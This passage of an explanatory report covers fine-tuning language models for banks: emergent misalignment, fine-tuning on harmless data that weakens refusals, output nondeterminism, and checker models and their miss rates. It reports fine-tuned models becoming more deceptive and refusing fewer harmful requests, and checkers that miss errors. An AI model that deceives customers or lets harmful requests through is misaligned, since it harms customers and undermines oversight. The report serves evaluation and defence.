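where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models, but newness may not be what protected them. LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, which may have limited the training's effect.

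Gemma's average is low, but it also had a shift of 0.425 in deception. If half its answers had been deceptive before training, about 71% would be deceptive afterwards. Such changes can go completely undetected in answers to the eight standard questions. Training on one set of flawed mathematics examples produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted deception by 0.31.

The wording of the test prompts can hide the effect too. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) added the same formatting instruction to every harmful training prompt, then tested the models with and without it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

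| Model | Medical, without instruction | Medical, with instruction | Finance, without instruction | Finance, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 6.3% | 32.5% |

A tester who left out the instruction would have passed all three medical models. Banks usually put standing instructions before each customer's question, often in both training and use, so they should test with those instructions included.

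### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. For a bank, these might include requests for help with fraud or money laundering. A firm therefore has to check whether its model still refuses such requests, even if its training data contains no bad advice. This problem differs from emergent misalignment, in which the model produces harmful content that users didn't ask for.

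Later studies have found the same weakness in other models, to varying degrees. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in standard models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, although harmful training data did more damage. Domingues and colleagues, however, trained control models on sound answers to the prompts from 12 of their flawed datasets and found almost no increase in bad behaviour, including dangerous content. Training on sound answers to such prompts may preserve caution better than training on mathematics.

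Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, which attribute the change to a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings. It argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports a similar view for models that process speech, which still detected harmful requests internally after fine-tuning but refused them less often. If models keep the ability to recognise harm, developers should be able to restore refusals without teaching them to recognise it again.

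The method in *RefusalGuard* limits how much training can change the internal patterns behind refusals, and it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA. But it can make a model somewhat less accurate. In a separate test with harmful training data, a Qwen model scored 63.5% on mathematics problems with this method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

### Checks for a regulated firm

A bank that reviews its training answers is unlikely to produce a model that advocates violence. The experiments that produced such models used data that was mostly or entirely bad, and ordinary human errors had little effect. If the bank's training data includes unsuitable past advice, the model is more likely to repeat that advice to new customers, as the warranty model copied past repairs. Smaller changes in honesty or willingness to refuse are also plausible, and an accuracy test on the approved task would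 not detect them.

Reviewers can estimate an upper limit on the share of bad examples by checking a random sample of the records. If compliance staff read 300 records and find no unsuitable recommendations, the 3/n rule puts the share below 1% with 95% confidence, or fewer than 60 in a training set of 6,000. Finding none in a sample of only 60 records would put the share below 5%, the level at which Wang and colleagues saw the first internal change. Reviewers need the customer's file, because a recommendation to invest for ten years may look sensible until they learn that the customer was 84 and needed the money for care. They should also take separate samples from products or branches with a history of complaints, where bad advice may be concentrated.

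The bank should then ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions, to separate changes caused by training from faults that were already there. For a model trained to answer questions about loans, the test questions could cover savings, debt problems and insurance, along with requests that the bank must refuse. The test needs many varied questions, because a model that has begun to mislead customers about their pensions could still pass all eight standard questions.

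## Whether the same question gets the same answer

When a bank compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, a changed answer may have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, because the same model can answer a question differently on a second run. In *LLM Output Drift* (November 2025), IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco measured how often this happens on financial tasks. Two small models gave identical outputs every time, while a much larger one rarely did. The researchers concluded that small models suit "all regulated tasks", but their results support a much narrower claim. Later work attributes much of the variation to the software that runs a model.

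### Sixteen runs per condition

The researchers gave five models three tasks:

- Answer questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using retrieved passages. One prompt asked for JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023, with a citation.
- Write a short client summary as a structured record, with a disclaimer that had to match a template exactly.
- Turn a request, such as the total of all transactions, into a query on an invented database.

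They fixed the order of the retrieved passages, since swapping two passages changes the prompt. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all. Temperature (T) controls how much randomness there is in sampling. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

p′(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / (sum of p(u)^(1/T) over all tokens u)

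As T approaches zero, the most likely token takes all the probability, so a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

The researchers compared two outputs by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer output. They counted the outputs as identical only if the result was zero, so either an extra comma or a changed fee was enough to make them different. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperatures of 0 and 0.2.

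| Model | Filing questions, 0 | Filing questions, 0.2 | Summaries, 0 | Summaries, 0.2 | Queries, 0 | Queries, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% |

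For the first four models, the higher temperature reduced repeatability only on the filing questions. This may be because describing a bank's risk factors involves many close choices between tokens, while writing a database query probably involves few. Under the formula, a temperature of 0.2 changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.88 and 0.12, so the second token still appears fairly often. If the probabilities start at 0.98 and 0.02, the second falls to about 4 in a billion.

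Some of the changes affected facts as well as wording. At a temperature of 0.2, up to 37.5% of Qwen's runs on filing questions had different citations or a figure outside a 5% tolerance. A bank would need a stricter test for fees, because a 5% tolerance treats £75 and £78 as the same.

### Why greedy decoding can vary

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the variation at temperature zero must come from the calculations. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

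Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the order of additions changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. The same question about early repayment can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities on a quiet night and on a busy morning. The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and every later token then depends on the changed text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the randomness in sampling.

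To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but an equally close choice between tokens in the loan reply could decide whether the word "not" appears.

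The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). The new kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This repeatability slows the server down. In a separate test on an 8-billion-weight model, the lab's server took 42 seconds to complete 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper proposes generating all text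 at normal speed, then checking and redoing it only for requests that need repeatability. A bank could use this approach for loan decisions but not for internal drafts.

### An extra source of variation in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab held that text generation normally doesn't require a GPU to add numbers in an order that depends on which part of it finishes first. Balusamy and Mohan (2026) found an exception in LoRA, which they describe in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*. At JPMorgan Chase, where they work, they had noticed inconsistent results from LoRA-trained models that check generated content against safety and policy rules.

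The problem arises in the first LoRA step, which reduces a long input to r numbers. Computing so few numbers would leave most of the GPU idle, so the serving program vLLM splits each sum into parts, computes them at the same time and adds each part to the total as it finishes. The rounding varies between runs because the parts finish in a different order.

Balusamy and Mohan tested three small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, on 50 mathematics questions and 50 programming tasks. They ran each prompt ten times with greedy decoding, one request at a time, so batching could not explain any differences. Later outputs differed from the first in 17.3% of comparisons on mathematics and 15.0% on programming, and some changes turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A bank that finds a small base model perfectly repeatable in testing therefore can't assume the same of its own LoRA version.

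The researchers' fix waits for all the parts and adds them in the same order every time, which made responses 1.0% to 2.6% slower. A bank could instead add the LoRA matrices to the original weights before use, which removes the separate LoRA step. Neither change prevents variation caused by batching.

### Whether small models suit all regulated tasks

The evidence for Khatchadourian and Franco's recommendation is weak even as a measure of repeatability. If 16 of 16 outputs are identical, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of identical outputs starts at 80.6%, so up to 19.4% of repeat runs could differ.

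The study doesn't isolate the effect of size either. The researchers ran Qwen on local hardware with Ollama, and the other four models on watsonx, IBM's cloud service. Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores, is IBM's own. GPT-OSS-120B's outputs varied just as much on simple database queries as on filing questions, and they varied no more at the higher temperature. The way watsonx ran that model may explain this pattern, but the study can't confirm it.

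In the Thinking Machines experiment, a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B became perfectly repeatable when only the kernels changed. Khatchadourian and Franco cite this experiment, but it is strong evidence against their suggestion that inconsistency in very large models is a property of the architecture. They report that Qwen stayed at 100% with up to 16 simultaneous requests. But the average response time on filing questions rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds, so many requests may have waited in a queue instead of running in one batch. If so, the test missed much of the effect of batching.

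In a follow-up study, *Replayable Financial Agents*, lead author Khatchadourian (2026) ran the same Qwen model eight times on each of 100 invented cases, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The model had to look up information with software tools, then choose a label such as "escalate" or "dismiss". All eight decisions agreed in every one of the 50 compliance cases, but in only 47 of the 50 cases about faulty financial data. These figures may be too high, because the software inserted a default label whenever it couldn't read the model's decision. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also didn't always repeat its outputs at temperature zero. Distinct outputs made up about 9% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-4o mini.

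Measured consistency depends on how many times each question is repeated. If a model gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a supplier can make a model look more consistent by repeating each question fewer times.

Newer large models often repeat their decisions but reach them in different ways. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 similar cases and ran each case three times. On average, about 95% of GPT's decisions and 94% of Claude's matched the most common decision for the case. When the comparison covered the full sequence of tool calls, including the inputs and results, agreement fell to 52% and 45%. In one case, Claude searched for earlier fixes using slightly different terms in each run. One search found nothing and the other two found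 a record of 50 similar cases, yet all three runs ended with "escalate". An auditor who saw only the decisions would not know that one of them was based on less evidence.

### Repeating the wrong answer

Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. That limitation alone should rule out approving a model for all regulated tasks. In one *DFAH-Bench* example, a written rule required a newer, smaller Granite model to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. Given a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, the model chose "investigate" instead of escalating in all three runs.

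In another part of the study, Khatchadourian asked two AI systems to judge whether an action was permissible in 108 invented banking situations, three times each. One system repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time but matched the written rules in only 54.5% of its answers. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1% of the time and matched the rules in 82.6% of its answers, so a bank choosing between them on repeatability would have picked the less accurate system. The more repeatable system gave wrong verdicts in all three runs for 46 situations, compared with 9 for the other.

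### Reworded questions

Customers rarely phrase a question exactly the same way, so a bank also has to test whether rewording changes the answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift*, altering the inputs raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. Many of those outputs may still have meant the same thing.

Ordinary SFT can make a model, at least a small one, less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used a single instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then scored the models' rankings of passages under ten other wordings of the instruction. Scores can range from 0 to 1, and the table gives their standard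 deviation, which is lower when wording mattered less.

| Model size | Before SFT | After SFT, short instruction | After SFT, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this variation by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest model, the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero with either training instruction, but the difference between the two instructions was statistically significant. A more detailed instruction may therefore leave a model more dependent on wording, although a Mistral model of similar size did not show this pattern.

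Choi varied the developer's instruction rather than the user's question, and none of the tasks were financial. The measure also compares average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 customers correctly under every wording, its average stays the same, but the ten wrong answers could go to different customers each time.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses GRPO to train models for consistency, arguing that retrieval doesn't solve the problem. One difficulty with retrieval is that a reworded question may bring up different passages. Formatting can matter too. When Khatchadourian changed only the syntax of the inputs to the two judging systems, the more repeatable system changed its verdicts about 8 percentage points more often than the other, after allowing for ordinary variation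 between runs.

### Changes of version

An update can change a model's answers even if each version is repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another type of GPU or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses differed significantly when the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version changed. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference near the start could change the rest of the reasoning.

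A bank that uses a hosted model may not know when such a change occurs. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an incident in which Anthropic traced random errors in Claude's output to faulty sampling software that affected only certain batch sizes. Khatchadourian warns that even when a bank runs a model on its own computers, the short name used to load it doesn't guarantee that the weights are the same as before.

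The bank can measure how many of its answers change after a supplier's update, which these studies don't do. It should run a fixed set of questions several times on the old version and the same number of times on the new one, with a realistic number of simultaneous requests. If the old version stated the correct repayment fee in all 20 runs and the new one gets it wrong in 15 out of 20, the update is almost certainly responsible. With only one run of each, the bank could not tell the effect of the update from ordinary variation.

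## Using a second model to check the answers

A model that is tested before release and after each update can still give a customer a wrong answer. To catch such errors, a bank can put a checker model between the first model and the customer. How much the checker helps depends on which errors it misses and how many good answers it holds back, but published scores often combine the two.

### How FinGuard learns financial rules

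FinGuard, which Dou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud presented in May 2026, checks for breaches of Chinese financial regulation. The researchers used a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, to extract prohibited practices and examples of violations from 3,120 regulatory documents, and software grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping groups and added violations that the software had missed. This produced 11 categories with 35 subcategories, such as forged loan documents, misleading marketing and failure to verify a customer's identity.

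Regulations describe what is forbidden but contain few examples of customers asking for it, so Qwen3.5-397B also wrote the questions. It produced 13,980 questions from keywords linked to the subcategories, then disguised each one in three ways. One way was to present a request to evade controls as a question about efficiency. Finally, it rewrote every question as a similar but lawful one. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Without these pairs, a checker could learn to flag any mention of fabrication.

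About a dozen models, including four with their safety training removed, gave over 1.4 million replies to the questions. Several Qwen models labelled the replies by majority vote. Dou and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 495,590 of the labelled questions and replies.

The second training stage used reinforcement learning through self-play, in which the same model writes questions and classifies them. In each round, software picks a category and an intended label, "safe" or "unsafe". The model writes a matching question and then classifies it eight times. As a classifier, it earns a reward when it gives the intended label. As a writer, it earns

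reward = exp(−(s − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.25

where s is the share of correct classifications. The writer earns 1 if the classifier is right four times out of eight and only 0.32 if it is right seven times. Training discards questions that the classifier gets right every time or wrong every time. The writer therefore learns to produce borderline questions. The weakness is that nobody checks the intended label. If the model means to write an illegal request but writes a lawful one, the classifier can lose its reward for being right.

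### FinGuard's misses and false alarms

The test set contains 1,020 pairs of questions and replies. Financial experts classed 744 of the questions and 315 of the replies as violations. They did this by confirming or revising automatic labels, which may have biased their judgements towards labels like those in the training data.

The main score is F1. If a checker correctly flags TP violations, misses FN and raises FP false alarms, its precision P is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right. Its recall R is TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations it catches. Then

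F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The last row of the table is a calculation for a program that flags everything.

| Checker | F1, questions | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| FinGuard after SFT | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| FinGuard after self-play | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| Flagging everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |

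Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Self-play added 6.1 points on questions but only 0.7 on replies. The researchers left replies out of self-play training because they had no reliable way to label new ones automatically.

The scores on questions are weaker evidence than the scores on replies. Because 73% of the test questions are violations, a program that flags every question scores higher than GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-397B and, narrowly, FinGuard after SFT. On replies, FinGuard leads the two large models by more than 20 points, but those models received only a prompt, while FinGuard had trained on data from the same process that produced the test.

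Dou and colleagues don't report separate rates for misses and false alarms, but the F1 score limits what they can be. For replies, an F1 score of 85.4% could mean that FinGuard missed 80 of the 315 violations and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every violation and wrongly flagged 107 of the 705 compliant replies. If both errors were equally common, it missed about 46 violations (15%) and wrongly flagged about 46 compliant replies (7%).

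A further test used ten policy documents from sources outside the training data and 100 questions that experts wrote to break those policies. Self-play on the documents raised F1 from 68.4% to 93.6%. Every question was a violation, so false alarms were impossible, and the scores mean that the model caught 52 violations before self-play and 88 after. This is a promising way to teach a checker a bank's own rules, but the test could not show whether the adapted model also flags more innocent customers.

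General-purpose checkers can miss many attacks and also flag many harmless cases. *FinVault* (2026) tested them on attacks against AI agents that carry out financial tasks. Llama Guard 4 detected 61.1% of the attacks but also flagged 29.9% of harmless cases. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged fewer harmless cases (12.2%) but detected only 22.1% of the attacks.

Even a perfect version of FinGuard would not catch every wrong reply. It receives the question, the reply and the list of prohibited practices, but not the customer's loan agreement. If the first model drops the word "not" and writes that the bank will charge a fee for early repayment, FinGuard has no document that shows this is false.

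### Finding errors in financial documents

Factual and logical errors are harder for a checker to learn. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu et al., August 2026) tested models on 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five experts reviewed them. A model had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error, which is a much stricter task than answering "safe" or "unsafe".

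GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 48.3%, although it may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B from 43.15% to 53.85%. The table gives F1 for some of the 15 error types.

| Error type | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible dates, such as 31 April | 70.5% | 80.0% |
| Missing numbers | 52.5% | 66.0% |
| Contradictory dates | 46.1% | 67.3% |
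| Contradictory statements | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Conflicting contract clauses | 25.5% | 29.4% |
| Ambiguous wording | 2.1% | 26.4% |

Detection of contradictory statements and dates improved by more than 20 points, but detection of conflicting clauses, which could matter a great deal in a loan agreement, barely improved. The training data may be partly responsible, because the researchers kept a planted error for training only if both GPT-4o and another Qwen model had found it and named its type. This filter excluded errors that those models could not detect.

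As with FinLLM, general financial training was no substitute for training on the task itself. Fin-R1, a finance model, scored 3.2%, while its base model scored 9.9%. Longer documents were also harder. The best F1 for any model was 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses.

Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents, with an average F1 of 63.6%. Depending on the category, 83% to 85% of their flags were correct, but they found only 44% to 61% of the errors. GPT-4o found more of the errors, 67% overall, but only 38% of its flags were correct. A bank that used it this way would spend most of its review time on sentences without errors.

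### Checking one claim at a time

Checking an answer is easier if the checker compares each statement with a source. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system from April 2026 that does this for answers about American company filings. The system first retrieves relevant text and tables, then splits the answer into single claims. It sorts the claims into six types, such as numbers, dates and calculated figures, because each type needs a different check.

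FinGround can check calculated figures that may not appear in the filing. If an answer gives a gross margin of 62.4%, for example, FinGround chooses a formula from a library of 47, takes revenue and costs from the filing's tables and calculates the margin itself, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It classes each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, then rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable claims with a citation to the relevant passage or table cell.

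The checker is a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 3,200 examples that GPT-4o had labelled. On claims from 1,200 answers, it had a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%, giving an F1 of 91.4%. GPT-4o reached 95.0% but took 18 times as long per claim.

Guo and colleagues also compared the whole FinGround system with GPT-4o, giving both the same retrieved evidence. On the FinQA questions, 3.6% of FinGround's claims were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's. But FinGround answered 75.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 75.8%, so removing unsupported claims didn't produce more correct answers. An answer can quote a filing accurately and still use the wrong year's figure. FinGround also introduced new errors in 4.1% of the claims it rewrote. A bank can avoid these errors by using the system's other mode, which removes doubtful claims without replacing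 them.

The checker's recall fell to 71.4% on a set of 50 claims when wrong figures were within 5% of the true ones. Stricter numerical checks caught 89% of these errors but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one financial firm used FinGround for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. They particularly valued explanations that showed the two conflicting figures side by side, and citations to a table cell let them check a claim in seconds. The researchers report a 6.1% false-alarm rate and a 3.8% miss rate, based on the analysts' corrections. The miss rate is probably too low, because it excludes errors that both the checker and the analyst missed. It is also based on 27 reported misses, which is 1.5% of the queries, so the 3.8% must be a percentage of something else, which the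 researchers don't specify. The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers treat the figures as guidance for design.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Let b be the share of bad answers from the first model, c the share of them that the checker catches, and f its false-alarm rate on good answers. Then

bad answers that get through = b × (1 − c)

good answers held for review = (1 − b) × f

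Suppose 2% of answers are bad and the checker catches 90% of them. In 100,000 answers, 200 bad ones get through instead of 2,000. If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of good answers, it holds back 4,900 of them. Staff therefore receive 6,700 flagged answers, of which 1,800, or 27%, are bad.

This checker's F1 would be 41%, but the same checker would score 92% on a test in which half the answers were bad. A bank therefore can't judge the workload from a supplier's F1 score. It needs c and f separately, and an estimate of b from its own replies.

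The figure of 200 also depends on the checker catching this model's errors at the same rate as it caught the errors in its own test. The table shows how the figure changes with catch rates from several experiments.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Bad answers that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The example above | 200 |
| 85.2% | FinGround on text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 296 |
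| 71.4% | FinGround on figures within 5% of the truth | 572 |
| 29.0% | Small models checking their own answers about medical images | 1,420 |

The last rate comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on five sets of medical questions. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To separate general leniency from a bias towards their own mistakes, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six without revealing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. For a checker that catches 90% of other models' errors, a bias of that size would lower its catch rate on its own errors to between 51% and 80%, and 410 to 973 bad answers would get through. Results may differ for text about loans than for medical images, but a bank should at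 least avoid using the same model to write and check answers.

Improving the first model can also make the checker look worse. Suppose the checker catches 1,800 of 2,000 bad answers, and more SFT then eliminates 1,000 of those 1,800. Staff have fewer bad answers to correct, but the 200 that the checker missed still reach customers, and its catch rate falls from 90% to 80%.

### When both models make the same mistake

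Choosing a checker from another company gives only partial protection, because the checker may make the same error as the first model and approve the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

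*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the same work, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. This does not contradict the result from Kim's team, who measured how often models agree when both are wrong, while the overlap measures how often they are wrong about the same item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, found that even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors, so combining them gained little.

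Combining AI systems can catch more errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. But combining systems also increases false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, independently of each other, together they wrongly flag 9.75%.

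All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that check clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made detection usable. The warranty insurer's model made this kind of error when it left a heater hose out of an engine repair, so a second model might miss it too. A fixed checklist of parts that usually go with a new engine might catch more of these errors.

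Small checkers also tend to err towards approval. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges, including FinGuard's base model Qwen3-8B, made about 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. A concrete test can counter this tendency. Jin and colleagues found that a model usually repeated its error when it solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, but did better when it had to check one specific detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative. FinGround's recalculation of a margin works similarly.

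### How much human reviewers catch

The calculation so far assumes that staff correct every bad answer the checker sends them, but reviewers miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Many firms rely heavily on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

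If bank staff caught a third of the 1,800 bad answers in their queue, they would approve the other 1,200. Adding the 200 that the checker missed, 1,400 bad answers would reach customers, compared with 2,000 without any checks. If staff caught 80%, 560 would reach customers. In both cases, staff would have approved most of these answers despite being warned about them.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), targets made up 10% of the items and individual reviewers missed more than half of them. Pooling more reviewers' judgements did not help. A checker should reduce this problem, since 27% of the answers it holds back are bad, compared with 2% of all answers, but too many false alarms would undo that benefit.

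A reviewer's mistake on a held answer may also be final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI checks on American food benefits, combined with ordinary human review. Failed corrections did more harm than missed flags, because flagged cases were not reviewed again, while unflagged cases could still go to ordinary review. A bank could have another employee recheck a sample of the answers that reviewers release. It could also add known errors to the queue and measure how many each reviewer catches, to test whether its human oversight works.

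### Passing uncertain questions to staff

Selective answering sends a question to staff when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence score might come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or from a separate checker. For the method to work, wrong answers must tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 answers are bad, and staff take over the 10,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores are no better than random, staff receive about 200 bad answers, and the error rate among the other 90,000 is still 2%. If the scores put 1,500 of the bad answers among the 10,000 that staff receive, the error rate among the rest falls to 0.56%.

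Two models with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed them to review 29.6%.

Confidence scores are least useful for errors the model makes with confidence. The finance-trained model that kept inserting "USD 3.3 billion" into unrelated summaries probably gave those tokens a high probability, so a confidence threshold might not have caught them. FinGround's confidence scores did moderately well on figures close to the truth, with an AUROC of 0.78. This means the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong claim 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues have not yet formally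 tested whether the scores are calibrated, so that claims with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A bank can choose a threshold without calibrated scores by grading a sample of answers, sorting them by confidence and finding the point above which errors are rare enough. It then has to test that threshold on new answers, because a threshold chosen to suit one sample will look better on that sample than on others. The 3,000 error-free answers needed to support a limit of one error in 1,000 must all score above the threshold. If only 60% of answers do, staff would have to collect about 5,000.
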